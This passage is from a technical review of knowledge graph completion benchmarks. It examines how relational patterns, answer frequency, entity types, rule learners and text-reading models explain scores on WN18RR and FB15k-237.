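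The study's stronger evidence comes from the Unstructured Model, which ignores relations. It scores a triple by the distance between head and tail, so it gives (begin, verb_group, start) and (begin, hypernym, start) the same score. Its Hits@10 on WN18RR was still competitive with that of some other models. The researchers suggest that the patterns of WN18RR may not differ much from one relation to another.

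The Unstructured Model is TransE with every relation vector set to zero (and the distance squared, which doesn't change the ranking). Zero is also the vector TransE needs for a symmetric relation. A third of test triples have their reverse in the training set, and for these a model can get the answer into the top ten just by putting linked words close together, whatever the relation between them.

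Training choices also change how large a model has to be. One RotatE model in the study scored 58.33% on WN18RR with vectors of 64 complex numbers, higher than Sun and colleagues' result with 500.

### Representing a pattern and learning it

A proof that a model can represent a pattern shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that training will find them. HolE and ComplEx are mathematically equivalent, yet Charpenay and Schockaert (2025), in *Less Is MuRE*, point out that they behave differently in training and that ComplEx does better in practice. The papers that introduced them report MRRs on FB15k of 0.524 for HolE and 0.692 for ComplEx. Since both models can represent the same patterns, the difference must come from training.

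A table that marks which patterns each model can infer also leaves out how tightly a pattern restricts a model. Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues observe in *Fantastic Knowledge Graph Embeddings and How to Find the Right Space* that some models proven able to infer a pattern score lower than models that lack this ability. They propose counting the vectors that satisfy a pattern, a set they call the pattern's solution space. For a symmetric relation, TransE has only one solution in any number of dimensions, the zero vector, while RotatE can use either 1 or −1 in each coordinate.

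RotatE represents every symmetric relation by a vector of 1s and −1s, which can cause errors when symmetric relations combine to form one that is not symmetric. In one paper's example, eBay has a business relationship with Amazon, Amazon has a joint project with Microsoft, and eBay is a customer of Microsoft. The first two relations are symmetric. Together they lead from eBay to Microsoft, so RotatE must represent "customer of" by the product of their vectors, which also contains only 1s and −1s. That makes "customer of" symmetric too, so RotatE wrongly predicts that Microsoft is a customer of eBay.

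This argument again assumes a perfect fit, but models with long vectors can fit the data approximately despite their restrictions. To make the restrictions visible, Nayyeri and colleagues cut the vectors to 10 dimensions. They included their own model, SpacEss, which rotates both head and tail and adds a shift, so it has infinitely many solutions for a symmetric relation.

| MRR at dimension 10 | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
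|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.159 | 0.093 |
| DistMult | 0.159 | 0.100 |
| ComplEx | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| RotatE | 0.132 | 0.323 |
| SpacEss | 0.183 | 0.393 |

RotatE is the only one of the four older models that can represent all the patterns. It came last on FB15k-237 but was well ahead of the other three on WN18RR. But the size of the solution space doesn't predict scores at ordinary dimensions. At those dimensions, SpacEss had an MRR of 0.337 on FB15k-237, level with RotatE, and its better version reached 0.469 on WN18RR, slightly below RotatE's 0.476.

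Nayyeri and colleagues also tried teaching SpacEss the patterns directly, by adding a penalty during training whenever the model broke a rule mined from the data. On FB15k-237, the MRR changed from 0.337 to between 0.335 and 0.340, depending on the type of rule. Either the model had already learned these rules, or they help with few of the test questions.

Charpenay and Schockaert question the crosses in the table as well. TransE can't represent symmetry if a true triple must satisfy t = h + r exactly. They consider a version in which each relation also has a width, so that a triple counts as true if, in every coordinate, the difference between tail and head lies between a lower and an upper limit:

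u⁻ ≤ t_i − h_i ≤ u⁺.

If the limits are −1 and 1, for example, swapping h and t doesn't affect the result, so the relation is symmetric and its entities need only be near each other. Charpenay and Schockaert say that a model captures a rule if the relations guarantee it for all possible entity vectors, including those of entities added later. They prove that TransE with widths can capture any set of symmetry and inversion rules without also capturing symmetry or inversion rules that don't follow from that set.

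TransE with widths still tends to answer with the entity in the question. For a symmetric relation, the limits on the difference between h_i and t_i must be equally far on either side of zero. A difference of zero therefore always falls between them, so the model treats every entity as related to itself. MuRE, the model that Charpenay and Schockaert recommend, can avoid this because it multiplies the head by a scale factor before shifting it. With a factor of −1, the limits apply to the sum of h_i and t_i instead, which is also how LineaRE represents symmetry. MuRE with widths still has trouble when symmetry and composition rules occur together, and it can capture transitive relations only approximately.

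The ability to represent composition can even be harmful. In TransE and RotatE, whether a composition holds depends only on the three relation vectors. In RotatE, for example, if the angles of r1 and r2 add up to those of r3, the rule applies to every pair of entities that r1 followed by r2 connects. A model that fits one instance of a rule exactly must therefore apply the rule everywhere, which Kim and Kim call over-generalization. This can cause many errors on FB15k-237, because some of its composition rules, such as the two about prequels, seldom hold.

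To measure the effect, Kim and Kim compared the average distance that a model assigns to these two rules' conclusions when they are in the graph with the average when they are absent. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model doesn't distinguish them. The ratio was 0.927 for TransE, 0.921 for RotatE and 0.869 for their own model, PogRE, which uses a full matrix for each relation. In PogRE, a rule becomes universal only after the model has been trained on d + 1 independent entities for which it holds, where d is the length of the entity vectors. On FB15k-237, d is 1,500, and even the birthplace rule has fewer pattern instances than that.

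### Scores as of September 2026

Kim and Kim's September 2026 comparison lists 22 embedding models, with MRRs from 0.226 to 0.506 on WN18RR and from 0.241 to 0.369 on FB15k-237. PogRE scores highest on both. The lowest scores are misleading because they are old results for TransE and DistMult that Kim and Kim copied from earlier papers. If Peng and Zhang's scores for TransE, DistMult and ComplEx replace the old ones, the FB15k-237 scores range only from 0.307 to 0.369. On WN18RR, every model except TransE scores at least 0.430 even with the old scores.

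RotatE, from 2019, has an MRR of 0.476 on WN18RR and 0.338 on FB15k-237 in the same table. New scoring functions have therefore raised MRR by about 0.03 on each benchmark in seven years. Better training alone raised DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.241 to 0.311, more than twice that gain.

Some newer models were designed to remove the limits described above, but the gains were modest. Rotate3D, for example, uses three-dimensional rotations, whose composition depends on order. Its MRR is 0.489 on WN18RR and 0.347 on FB15k-237, which is 0.013 and 0.009 higher than RotatE's. Order-dependent composition may not be the only reason for the improvement.

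Models still rank differently on the two benchmarks. SpeedE scores 0.023 higher than TuckER on WN18RR but 0.038 lower on FB15k-237. HAKE, designed to represent hierarchies, comes second on WN18RR with 0.497 but thirteenth on FB15k-237 with 0.346.

Hierarchy, which is separate from the three patterns, plausibly explains some of these differences. Cao and colleagues estimate how tree-like each graph is by its curvature, which is more negative for more tree-like graphs. Their estimates are −2.54 for WN18RR and −0.65 for FB15k-237. They also list scores for MuRE and its hyperbolic counterpart, MuRP. Hyperbolic space is curved, and the room in it grows as fast as the branches of a tree. MuRP has a higher MRR than MuRE on WN18RR (0.481 against 0.465) but nearly the same MRR on FB15k-237 (0.335 against 0.336).

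## Points earned without any of the three patterns

Well-trained models get similar scores on FB15k-237, whatever patterns they can represent. One reason is that the likely answer to many of its questions depends mostly on the relation. A model that has learned which answers are common, or what kind of entity the relation takes, can rank the right answer high without applying a symmetric, inverse or compositional rule.

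### Guessing the most frequent answer

Take an invented relation, breakfast_drink, that links each of 1,100 people to one drink. The training set has 1,000 of these triples and the test set has 100. A program ignores the person in the question and always lists the drinks from the most to the least common in training:

| Drink | Training triples | Test triples | Rank | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
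| Coffee | 600 | 60 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tea | 250 | 25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Juice | 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Milk | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |

On tail questions, the method's MRR is 0.77 and its Hits@1 is 60%, although it uses no information about any particular person. On head questions, such as (?, breakfast_drink, coffee), its MRR is only about 0.002, which lowers the overall MRR to 0.39. The people in the test set have no breakfast_drink triple in training, so all the tea, juice and milk drinkers from the training set rank above them.

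Jain, Murty and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Matrix-Tensor Factorization for Knowledge Base Inference*, ran the same kind of program on real datasets, using tail questions only:

| MRR on tail questions | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 0.249 | 0.331 | 0.031 |
| DistMult | 0.447 | 0.341 | 0.759 |

DistMult was the best of the four models they tested on FB15k-237, and it barely beat the guess. The questions it got right were often ones like the language of a website, where the answer was English. They note that English was the most frequent answer, so DistMult had probably not worked out the language of each site.

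They attribute this to the lack of direct links in FB15k-237, which leaves a model with little information except which entities usually follow the relation. A second program, which ranked entities by how often they occur with the entity in the question, had an MRR of 0.0001 because the direct-link filter guarantees that the right answer has a count of zero.

The frequency guess is nearly useless on WN18, because few words share the same related forms or broader terms. Jain and colleagues did not test WN18RR, but the guess probably fails there too. The best-connected word in WN18RR has 482 links, compared with 7,614 for the best-connected entity in FB15k-237.

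The near-tie on FB15k-237 has not lasted. *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021) lists tail-only MRRs of 0.439 for DistMult and 0.452 for RESCAL, an older model that uses a full matrix for each relation. So the 2017 result was partly due to weak training. Still, the guess gets almost three quarters of RESCAL's score without any training. The comparison covers only tail questions, the half of the benchmark that is easier for both the guess and the models.

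### Giving popular answers less weight

One way to reduce the value of such guesses is to count questions with popular answers for less. Gul and Bhat (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, describe an early version by Mohamed and colleagues, whose weighted scores showed embedding models doing much worse on rare entities than the usual averages suggest. Moon and Ko (2025), in *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?*, give each question the weight

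weight = 1 / (ε + d)^β,

where d is the number of training triples that contain the correct answer, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 0, every question counts equally. The higher β is, the more the rare answers count.

In the breakfast example, β = 1 makes the four drinks count equally, since coffee has twelve times as many test questions as milk but each coffee question has a twelfth of the weight. The program's MRR on tail questions falls from 0.77 to (1 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.52, the same score that a program putting the four drinks in random order would get on average. The weights remove everything the program gained from frequency, but it still gets points for ranking the drinks above all other answers.

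Moon and Ko tested two embedding models, TuckER and RotatE, and two models that learn explicit rules, pLogicNet and RNNLogic. Their score is almost identical to MRR when β = 0:

| Model | FB15k-237: β = 0 | β = 0.8 | WN18RR: β = 0 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 0.355 | 0.194 | 0.469 | 0.367 |
| pLogicNet | 0.324 | 0.204 | 0.474 | 0.354 |
| RNNLogic | 0.320 | 0.170 | 0.482 | 0.368 |
| RotatE | 0.314 | 0.177 | 0.464 | 0.375 |

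The scores fall by 37% to 47% on FB15k-237 and by 19% to 25% on WN18RR, which fits the idea that popular answers matter more on FB15k-237. The models' ranking also changes. RotatE goes from last to first on WN18RR, and pLogicNet overtakes TuckER on FB15k-237.

These falls reflect a lack of evidence as well as guessing. A rare entity has few training triples, so even a model that relied entirely on inference would have less evidence about it. In WN18RR, some test words never occur in training, so d is zero and the nearly impossible questions with these words as answers get the largest weight. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.8, for example, such a question would count about 40 times as much as one whose answer has a single training triple.

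The new ranking also depends on the weighting formula. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) extends the weights to account for how common a relation is for the entity concerned. For example, the relation "organization" makes up 91% of Brunei's links, so a question about it counts for less. With these weights, TuckER falls from 0.353 to 0.098 on FB15k-237, and RotatE falls from 0.464 to 0.120 on WN18RR. pLogicNet, which came last on WN18RR under the earlier weights at β = 0.8, comes first at every value of β.

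### Entity types

An embedding model can learn entity types without any labels, because entities that often occur as tails of the same relation tend to get similar vectors. Jain and colleagues' tests include a model, called E, that can learn little else. Its score is the sum of two separate terms:

score = h · r_s + t · r_o,

where · multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The first term measures how well the head suits the relation and the second how well the tail does. In a tail question, the head and relation are the same for every candidate, so the first term can't affect the order. E therefore gives the same list of countries to everyone whose nationality is in question.

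Even so, E's MRR on the tail questions of FB15k-237 was 0.307, 90% of DistMult's in the same tests. E's MRR on WN18 was 0.024. Types help much less on WN18, because knowing that the answer must be a noun still leaves thousands of candidates.

Gul and Bhat cite similar evidence from a different task, judging whether a triple is true or false. On the YAGO3-TC dataset, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that simple methods based on types did as well as more complex embedding models.

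### Relations that link everything to everything

For some relations, knowing an entity's type is enough to answer questions in both directions. Akrami and colleagues call these Cartesian product relations, because they link every head in one set to every tail in another. Their example is the relation between sports teams and player positions. Every team in a given professional league has the same positions, so a team's history is irrelevant.

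Filtered ranking makes these questions even easier. Suppose a league has 30 teams and 20 positions, and the dataset contains all 600 team-position triples. When a test question asks for one of a team's positions, the filter removes the other 19 because they are also known answers. Any model that ranks positions above other entities then puts the correct answer first. If the question asks for the team, the filter removes the other 29 teams. With several sports in the graph, the model must also tell football teams from baseball teams, but this is still a distinction between types.

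Akrami and colleagues found 142 Cartesian product relations among the 1,345 relations in FB15k, and they attribute 60% of them to the joining of edges at mediator nodes. ConvE's MRR was 0.881 on the Cartesian product relations in the test set, but 0.444 on relations that were not reversed, duplicated or Cartesian. If a relation already links most of the possible pairs, a simple rule predicts the remaining pairs. On nine relations, the rule's average Hits@10 was 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for TransE.

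Akrami and colleagues object that nobody needs a program to predict whether an American football team has a quarterback. Their figures are for FB15k, but FB15k-237 probably has some of these relations too. The direct-link filter doesn't affect a team's other positions, which can stay in the training set.

### What AnyBURL scores with and without named entities

Embedding models don't reveal which evidence they used for an answer. AnyBURL, which turns random walks into rules, is easier to examine because its rules are readable and many of them name a particular entity. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, illustrate the difference with four rules and invented confidences:

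| A person speaks | if the person lives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| a language | in a country where it is an official language | 0.80 |
| English | in any country | 0.62 |
| French | in France | 0.88 |
| German | in Germany | 0.95 |

The first rule is a composition, though it follows one of its relations in reverse. The second is little more than a guess based on frequency, since it applies to everyone with a recorded country of residence. Eiter and colleagues describe an even simpler kind of AnyBURL rule, which has an empty body and predicts the same entity regardless of the query. The rules about French and German link two named entities in a single step.

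Nearly all of AnyBURL's rules contain a named entity. *SAFRAN* (Ott, Meilicke and Samwald, 2021) used AnyBURL to learn general rules with up to three steps on FB15k-237 and up to five on WN18RR, but limited rules with named entities to one step. Only 53,578 of the 1.97 million rules learned for FB15k-237 were general, as were 7,329 of the 71,538 learned for WN18RR.

The 2021 paper on biomedical graphs reports what happens when AnyBURL has to do without its named-entity rules. The scores are again for tail questions only:

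| AnyBURL | FB15k-237: MRR | Hits@1 | WN18RR: MRR | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 0.432 | 35.4% | 0.527 | 49.0% |
| General rules only | 0.362 | 29.2% | 0.482 | 44.5% |

Removing rules that name specific entities lowers the MRR by 16% on FB15k-237 and 9% on WN18RR. The remaining general rules include symmetry, which accounts for most of their MRR on WN18RR. Reversing training triples alone gives an MRR of about 0.347 on that dataset, so longer rules add roughly 0.135, or a quarter of the MRR obtained with all rules.

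On FB15k-237, the direct-link filter prevents one-step general rules from reaching any correct answer, so the whole 0.362 must come from rules with at least two steps. Much of that score may not require multi-step inference, though, because the frequency guess gets 0.331 on the same tail questions. The two methods must often succeed on the same questions, since otherwise a program that used both should score far higher than 0.432. For example, a path through an American actor's fellow actors may lead to the USA, which is also the most common answer. AnyBURL scores only about 0.10 more than the guess, and one-step rules with named entities may supply part of that difference. Head questions could leave more room for inference, since the guess should do badly on them.

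Ott and colleagues also tested AMIE+, a later version of AMIE, on questions in both directions. With its default settings, AMIE+ learns no rules with named entities. Its MRR was 0.172 on FB15k-237 and 0.358 on WN18RR, compared with 0.355 and 0.494 for AnyBURL. The programs differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to named entities. On WN18RR, AMIE+ had a Hits@1 of 35.5% and a Hits@10 of 36.2%, almost exactly what a program would score by only reversing triples. Akrami and colleagues reported a similar MRR for AMIE on WN18RR, 0.357, but a much higher one on FB15k-237, 0.308. Different settings, perhaps including named entities, might explain the higher score.

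AnyBURL also needs far fewer rules on WN18RR than on FB15k-237. In Eiter and colleagues' hour-long run, it reached an MRR of 0.496 on WN18RR and 0.332 on FB15k-237. When they kept only the 64 WN18RR rules with the most support, fewer than one in a thousand, the MRR was still 0.418. Keeping a similar proportion on FB15k-237 left 5,338 rules and an MRR of only 0.200.

The score on FB15k-237 seems to depend on combining many weak clues. Ott and colleagues' program SAFRAN takes AnyBURL's rules and groups those that make nearly the same predictions. It uses the highest confidence within each group and combines the groups with noisy-or, so several independent clues can outweigh one strong rule. In their example, the single best rule ranked heavy metal first as Bryan Adams's genre, but the combined evidence correctly ranked pop rock first. SAFRAN raised the MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.355 to 0.389,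 above all 22 embedding models in Kim and Kim's comparison. On WN18RR, it raised the MRR only from 0.494 to 0.502.

### Frequency and type as legitimate evidence

Some researchers see nothing wrong with earning points this way. Li and colleagues, in their 2021 study of how embedding models extrapolate, treat the number of training triples that combine a relation with an answer as evidence for that answer. They regard it as a sign of entity type. If the question is where someone was born, Florida should be more likely than the film *Iron Man*, whoever the person is. They divided the test questions of FB15k-237 into three equal groups by this number, and all six models they tested did better where it was higher. They found the same on WN18RR. (Answers that often occur with a relation also tend to have more training data in general, so type may not be the only reason.)

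Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues give two practical reasons for using rules with named entities. First, the graph may not record the official language of France, so the general rule about languages can't apply to people who live there. Second, even when the language is recorded, the general rule's confidence is roughly an average over all countries, so a rule about Germany can be more accurate for people in Germany.

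This is a good argument if the goal is to fill in a graph, at least for rules that use something known about the person. Guessing by frequency alone is less useful, because it would record English as the language of every website, including the minority in other languages. Moon and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on the purpose. Researchers looking for new drugs are usually more interested in rare diseases and little-studied genes than in further confirmation of well-known facts.

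If frequency and type are legitimate evidence, a good model should use them. Its MRR will then include the points gained from them, so MRR still isn't a measure of reasoning.

### Models that read names and descriptions

The models discussed so far treat each entity as an arbitrary label. If a number replaced "sugar maple" throughout WN18RR, their scores would stay the same. Text-based models instead read the names and descriptions of entities, and some ask a language model for help. The model that Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *KERMIT* works in three steps:

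1. A language model receives the entity in the question, its description, the relation and five example triples. It lists at least five possible answers and describes what they have in common.
2. Two copies of BERT, a smaller language model, turn text into vectors. One reads the question together with the list and description from the first step, and the other reads the description of each candidate. Both learn from the training triples.
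3. The program ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the question's.

The 2025 version of the paper compares KERMIT with several other models:

| Model | WN18RR: MRR | Hits@1 | FB15k-237: MRR | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE (no text) | 0.476 | 42.8% | 0.338 | 24.1% |
| SimKGC | 0.666 | 58.7% | 0.336 | 24.9% |
| KICGPT | 0.549 | 47.4% | 0.412 | 32.7% |
| KERMIT | 0.700 | 62.9% | 0.359 | 26.6% |
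| KERMIT, first step's output only | 0.480 | 37.4% | 0.286 | 22.0% |

SimKGC uses descriptions but no large language model, while KICGPT gives a large language model many worked examples from the graph. In the comparison, KERMIT has the highest MRR on WN18RR and KICGPT the highest on FB15k-237.

Giving models text to read raises scores on WN18RR far more than any new scoring function has, probably because the text often contains or suggests the answer. The answer to (cover, derivationally_related_form, ?) is "covering", which can be guessed from the spelling. A definition of "sugar maple" will normally call it a maple, which is its hypernym. The derivationally_related_form and hypernym relations make up about three quarters of the test set. Definitions also help with test words that never occur in training, since a model can read a word's definition even if it has no triples for that word.

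On FB15k-237, text helps less, and KERMIT's MRR is about the same as TuckER's. Li, Yu and colleagues give the example of the Seattle Seahawks, whose description doesn't mention the team's colours. Many questions also have several correct answers. Beef, for example, contains both protein and iron, so a language model can't predict which one the test triple contains.

The language model may also have been trained on the answers. WordNet is public, Freebase took much of its material from Wikipedia, and language models learn from large amounts of web text. Li, Yu and colleagues chose language models because they can serve as an "implicit database". In the last row of the table, KERMIT represents the question with only the language model's list and description, and still matches RotatE's MRR on WN18RR. This gives some idea of how much the language model contributes, but it doesn't measure memorization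 alone, because the model was also given a description and five examples, and BERT learned from the training triples. The scores come from Phi-3-medium, a small language model from 2024, so current models may well have memorized more.

The paper has no test that separates remembered answers from inferred ones. The usual test uses facts newer than the language model's training data, but FB15k-237 has none because Freebase closed in 2016.

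## Scoring a model pattern by pattern

An overall MRR averages over questions that a model can answer by reversing a training triple and questions that need a longer inference or a lucky guess. In *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, Ben Rim, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) object that such an average does not show where a model systematically succeeds or fails. One remedy is to divide the test set into groups and score each separately.

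If every test triple belongs to exactly one group, the overall score is a weighted sum:

MRR = s1 × MRR1 + s2 × MRR2 + … + sn × MRRn,

where s1 to sn are the groups' shares of the test triples. Hits@k splits in the same way.

A high score on a small group therefore adds little to a model's overall score. On WN18RR, Kim and Kim report that RotatE has an MRR of 0.661 on the relations also_see and similar_to combined. These relations make up about 1.6% of the training triples. If their share of the test set is similar, they contribute only about 0.01 to RotatE's overall MRR of 0.476. Scores on small groups are also unreliable. Every model in that comparison except TransE has a perfect MRR of 1.0 on similar_to, but this relation has 80 training triples and probably only about three test triples.

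### WN18RR without its symmetric relations

The four relations that are wholly or partly symmetric make up about 37% of WN18RR. One of them, derivationally_related_form, has 1,074 of the 3,134 test triples, and the other three should add about 90. By Peng and Zhang's count, 1,086 test triples have their reverse in training, which is about 93% of this group. Suppose RotatE ranks the right answer first for all of these and gets almost nothing for the other 7%:

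| Group | Share of test triples | RotatE's MRR | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric relations | 37.2% | 0.93 | 0.346 |
| All other relations | 62.8% | 0.21 | 0.130 |
| Whole test set | 100% | | 0.476 |

RotatE's MRR of 0.21 on the other relations depends on the assumption that its MRR on the symmetric ones is 0.93. If the latter were 0.90 or 1.00 instead, the former would be 0.22 or 0.17, respectively. In each case, removing the symmetric relations cuts RotatE's score by more than half, to well below the 0.338 it gets on FB15k-237. Nearly two thirds of WN18RR is therefore harder for RotatE than FB15k-237, even though its overall score is higher on WN18RR.

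Leaving out the symmetric relations would lower TransE's MRR less than RotatE's. TransE's zero vector ranks the entity in the question first, so its MRR on symmetric relations can be about 0.5 at most. When Peng and Zhang excluded that entity from the possible answers, the right answer moved from second place to first for 27.1% of all questions. If all of these questions involve symmetric relations, TransE's MRR on that group is at least 0.36. Since its overall MRR is 0.242, its MRR on the other relations must then be between 0.09 and 0.17. RotatE leads TransE by 0.234 on the whole test set, but without the symmetric relations the lead would be only about 0.04 to 0.12.

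The lead grows instead when two models handle symmetry equally well. Kim and Kim's own model, PogRE, leads RotatE by 0.030 on WN18RR, and that lead would grow to 0.030/0.628, or about 0.048.

### How a change of shares can reverse two models

Removing a group is an extreme change of shares, but a milder one can also change which model wins. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns*, scored seven embedding models on groups of FB15k-237 triples. On relations with an inverse, TransE has an MRR of 0.592 and HAKE, the model designed for hierarchies, has 0.581. On relations that a two-step composition predicts, HAKE leads by 0.418 to 0.402. Now imagine two test sets that contain only these two kinds of relation, in different proportions:

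| Inverse | Composition | TransE, MRR | HAKE, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.440 | 0.451 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.554 | 0.548 |

HAKE scores higher in the first row and TransE in the second, although the models themselves are the same in both. The order changes when inverse relations reach about 59% of the triples. This calculation treats the groups as separate, but in FB15k-237 they overlap because one relation can have an inverse and also follow from a composition. The group scores therefore don't simply add up to the overall MRR.

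### What a group of relations contains

Most studies that report scores by pattern first classify the relations by pattern, then label each test triple with the pattern of its relation. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* does this with the relations it classified at 97% confidence. Symmetric relations were the easiest for the models, and antisymmetric and composite relations were about equally hard.

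The last part of this result is less informative than it looks, because the antisymmetric and composite groups overlap heavily. The study classifies 205 of the 237 relations in FB15k-237 as antisymmetric and 147 as composite, so at least 115 (205 + 147 − 237) are both. That is at least 78% of the composite relations. With this much overlap, the two groups are likely to get similar scores, whatever the models have learned about either pattern.

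Labelling triples by relation also doesn't show whether the pattern could help predict a particular triple. Nationality might count as a composite relation because of the birthplace rule, but the rule can't be used for a person whose birthplace is missing from the training set. Setting a high minimum confidence doesn't solve this, since a rule that is always right may apply to only three people. The 147 composite relations are 62% of the relations in FB15k-237. If they also supply 62% of the test questions, reliable two-step rules can answer fewer than a quarter of the group's questions, because such rules can answer only 14% of all the questions in the dataset.

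Predicting symmetric relations can be a very different task in each dataset. Kim and Kim scored relations they judged truly symmetric, although the data contain relatively few instances of them. RotatE's MRR was 0.661 on those in WN18RR and 0.121 on those in FB15k-237, such as marriage and friendship. The direct-link filter probably explains much of the gap, since RotatE can represent symmetry equally well in both datasets.

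A more informative design would split each group again, into triples whose rule body has a supporting instance in the training set and triples whose rule body doesn't. For the birthplace rule, it would compare people whose birthplace and its country are both in the training set with people for whom one of these is missing. If a model predicts nationality equally well for both sets, its score on this "composite" relation probably depends little on the composition. The two sets should be similar in other ways, such as the number of training triples per person, because the nationality of well-documented people is easier to predict in general.

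### Does theoretical ability predict the scores?

Jin and colleagues asked whether a model that can represent a pattern does better on the relations that follow it. They mined rules with AMIE3, a newer version of AMIE, and set minimum values for two measures: PCA confidence and head coverage, the share of a relation's triples that the rule correctly predicts. The second minimum excludes rules that are reliable but hardly ever apply. These are the numbers of relations they found in FB15k-237:

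| Minimum PCA confidence | Minimum head coverage | Symmetric | Inverse | Multiple | Two-step composition | Three-step composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 49 | 111 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 26 | 11 | 22 | 62 | 147 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 28 | 26 | 32 | 96 | 203 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 31 | 48 | 55 | 162 | 233 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 31 | 67 | 73 | 185 | 233 |

A relation is "multiple" if another relation linking the same two entities in the same direction implies it, as with near-duplicates. The number of symmetric relations rises from 6 to 26 when the minimum confidence is lowered from 0.9 to 0.8, and hardly changes below that. This fits the earlier estimate that a perfectly symmetric relation in FB15k-237 should have a confidence of about 0.82.

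Jin and colleagues used the settings in the second row for the scores. At those settings, WN18RR has three symmetric relations, no inverse or multiple relations, and no two-step compositions. Three of its relations have three-step rules, but the bodies of these rules consist of the predicted relation itself and two symmetric relations. In effect, such a rule copies a triple from one pair of words to a pair of related words. Jin and colleagues decided that this was not composition in any meaningful sense, so they dropped the three-step group from WN18RR. They also dropped it from FB15k-237, because there it overlapped almost completely with the other groups.

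That left FB15k-237 as the only dataset on which they could compare several patterns. The table gives the MRR of each model, with a dagger where, according to Jin and colleagues, the model can't represent the pattern:

| Model | Symmetric | Inverse | Multiple | Two-step composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.282† | 0.592 | 0.500† | 0.402 |
| RotatE | 0.277 | 0.590 | 0.485† | 0.407 |
| HAKE | 0.278 | 0.581 | 0.495† | 0.418 |
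| PairRE | 0.295 | 0.597 | 0.494 | 0.424 |
| DualE | 0.253 | 0.559 | 0.475 | 0.397 |
| DistMult | 0.264 | 0.603† | 0.505† | 0.338† |
| ComplEx | 0.174 | 0.296 | 0.247† | 0.339† |

Jin and colleagues conclude that being able to represent a pattern in theory does not guarantee that a model will get better results on it. TransE can't represent symmetry, but it scores higher on symmetric relations than five of the six models that can. DistMult has the highest score on inverse relations even though it can't represent inversion. Composition is the only pattern for which all the models that can represent it score higher than those that can't.

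For the first three patterns, however, the way FB15k-237 was built is enough to explain the result. Symmetry, inversion and multiple relations all let a model infer one direct link between two entities from another link between the same two, and the direct-link filter left no test triple that a model could predict this way. Of the four groups, most models score highest on the inverse one, so its relations must be easy for some other reason, perhaps because few entities are plausible answers.

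WN18RR has no such filter, and its scores do match the theory. In Jin and colleagues' plot of results on its symmetric relations, TransE did considerably worse than the other six models. Their negative answer therefore applies mostly to FB15k-237.

The evidence on composition is weak for a different reason: the two models that can't represent it, DistMult and ComplEx, also scored lower overall. On the full FB15k-237 test set, Jin and colleagues' versions scored about 0.29 and 0.26, compared with about 0.33 for TransE, RotatE and HAKE. Dividing each model's composition score by its overall score gives 1.17 for DistMult, 1.22 for TransE and 1.30 for ComplEx. Relative to its overall score, ComplEx therefore does better on composition than TransE. Peng and Zhang's version of ComplEx reached 0.313 overall, so better training might have closed much of the gap in overall scores.

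Jin and colleagues also found that when one model was much better overall, it was better on the individual patterns too, but models with similar overall scores could differ on particular patterns. As an example of such a difference, they write that HAKE is slightly weaker than TransE and RotatE on all patterns, but in their table HAKE has the highest composition score of the three.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether the models do better on entities that occur more often. The models did better on inverse and multiple relations, as one would expect from having more training data. As entities became more frequent, scores on composition first fell and then rose, while scores on symmetric relations fell in both datasets. The researchers suggest that a symmetric relation leaves a model few choices for the relation's vector, so an entity with many other relations can't easily take the position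 that symmetry requires.

### A correction that counts evidence against an answer

Jin and colleagues then tried to raise the scores on each pattern without retraining the models. Their method, Score-based Patterns Adaptation (SPA), also scores the triple in the body of a rule that predicts the answer. For a symmetric relation, for example, it scores (t, r, h) as well as (h, r, t). With a single rule, the new score is

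new score = model's score + λ × (rule's score − model's score),

where λ is a weight that the researchers choose for each pattern. With several rules, the method averages the corrections and gives more weight to the more confident rules.

On inverse relations, SPA raised the MRR of TransE from 0.592 to 0.649 and that of PairRE from 0.597 to 0.676. The permitted values of λ suggest that these gains don't come from making the models use patterns they had failed to use. A λ between 0 and 1 would average the model's score and the rule's, but for the symmetric, inverse and multiple patterns, the researchers tried only ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±5, ±10, ±50 and ±100. A λ of 1 replaces the model's score with the rule's, and every other value they tried subtracts one score from a multiple of the other.

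An example from the paper shows the effect. The question asks for a sport at the 1980 Summer Olympics, and the expected answer is rowing. The rule relies on another relation between Olympic Games and sports that is nearly a duplicate. With RotatE as the model, five of the sports rank as follows:

| Sport | Rank by model's score | Rank by rule's score | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing (expected answer) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
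| Gymnastics | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Swimming | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Volleyball | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Canoe slalom | below 6 | below 6 | 1 |

The model's score and the rule's score both rank gymnastics, swimming and volleyball above rowing, but the combined score ranks rowing above them. No average of the two scores could do this, so a higher value on one of them must have lowered an answer's combined score.

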